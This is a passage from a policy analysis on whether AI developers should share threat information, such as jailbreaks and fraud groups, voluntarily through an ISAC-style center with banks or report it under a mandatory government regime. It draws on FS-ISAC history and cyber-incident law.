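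Making contributors visible may work better in ordinary times. Anderson recalled that in FS-ISAC's early days, banks were reluctant to put their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. Once members "actually saw who was sharing, they shared more", she said. This is one person's recollection, and many firms still want anonymity. But anonymity is hard to preserve among a handful of AI developers, so they would lose less by being named within the group than a bank among thousands would.

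A center that included both developers and banks could also be more useful than one limited to either group, because members could combine the prompts developers see with the payments banks see. If the AI-ISAC's planners admit both, a developer would get information from banks that it can't get from a rival, and would have less to lose by helping a bank than by helping a rival.

### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

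All these designs rely on companies choosing to share. The alternative is to require developers to report serious incidents to the government, as Congress did for certain other organisations in a 2022 law on cyber incidents. Such a requirement can take years to have any effect. In February 2026, nearly four years after that law passed, Andersen was still hoping to make an announcement about the regulation within weeks.

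Officials use mandatory reports to learn what happened, usually after the event, so that they can respond and look for patterns. A voluntary warning helps another company know what to look for while the attacker is still active. If Developer A reported the invoice group to a government office, Developer B would benefit only if that office passed the details on quickly, and the early ISACs found the government's warnings slow.

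Under the task force's plans, a reporting duty could discourage companies from being candid with each other, as the FMF warned in May 2026. Michael's system would cover jailbreaks, which FMF members already share with each other. For example, a Google engineer might tell OpenAI about a possible jailbreak on Monday, and Google might confirm it and report it to the government on Friday. The Monday message would then be evidence that Google knew four days before it reported, at a time when officials are warning companies about delayed notification. Next time, Google's lawyers might tell the engineer to wait until Friday to tell anyone, and OpenAI would find out four days later than it otherwise would have.

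Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that candour inside a private group does little for people outside it. The victims of the invoice group don't belong to the FMF, and neither do most of the developers the group might move to. Voluntary sharing also lets a company choose which of its failures to disclose, and when. The task force's complaint suggests that officials think companies have used this freedom to delay. Mandatory reporting would at least make it illegal for a free-rider to share less than a set minimum.

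They can also point to banks, which had to report intrusions to their regulators while also sharing through FS-ISAC. The center still grew, although nobody measured whether members became more guarded about what they shared.

The FMF's warning therefore supports separating the two systems more than it supports having only a voluntary one. Congress or the task force could state that a message to another developer doesn't start the deadline for a mandatory report and that regulators can't use it as evidence of late reporting. The 2015 Act already limits regulators' use of shared threat information, but it may not cover every jailbreak and could soon expire. The developers would also have to accept some duty to report in return, and the task force has until February to decide whether to propose one.
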